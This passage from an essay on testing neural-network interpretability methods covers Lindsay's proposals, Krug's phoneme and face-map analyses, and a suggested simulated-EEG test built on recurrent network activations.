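In one of Lindsay's examples, an analysis separates a digit classifier's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to noise in the picture. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should make the classifier more accurate. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing all the results, including failures.

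Lindsay and Bau later made a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, published in *Cognitive Systems Research*. Lindsay has also proposed merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field, and told *The Transmitter* that neuroscience would probably benefit most.

Research on artificial networks has already corrected some expectations from neuroscience. Lindsay's main example is neuroscientists' long-held view that a cell's selectivity is a sign of its importance. Another example comes from a study of recurrent networks, which found that the distances between responses to different stimuli depended partly on features of the network unrelated to its function. Krug's phoneme clusters are based on such distances, so they may also partly reflect features unrelated to function.

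Researchers disagree about whether the right answer should be known in advance. Jonas and Kording chose the chip because the answer was known, and Krug regrets the lack of standard tests with known similarities between groups. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works, because people who know the answer can unconsciously guide an analysis towards it. They may also choose only simple test cases that suit the method. Both approaches are useful. Testing a method on a planted error shows whether it can find anything at all, and using it on an ordinary network shows whether it can find something new.

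ERP methods would need some preparation for such a test, because most networks have neither noise nor electrodes. A researcher could take a recurrent network, which has activity over time, and calculate the signal at each imaginary electrode as

voltage(t) = m₁a₁(t) + m₂a₂(t) + … + noise(t),

where the weights m₁, m₂ and so on determine how strongly the electrode picks up each unit. Someone else would analyse these voltages as an ordinary EEG recording, without access to the activations. Comparing the conclusions with the true activations would show how often the ERP analysis missed a difference or dated it too late. For instance, if a word raises one unit by 2 and lowers another by 2, an electrode that weights them equally records no change. Lindsay warns, in the case of noise, that such additions can strongly affect the results, so the test would have to cover a range of plausible weights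 and noise levels.

Krug's maps of face photographs reach the third of Lindsay's four levels, since they suggest which biases to look for in a system built on VGG16. To reach the fourth, a researcher could switch off the units that distinguish one category on the map and measure the system's errors on new photographs from every category. If the map is a good guide to function, the errors should change more for that category than for the others, and more than they do after switching off random units of similar activity in the same layer.
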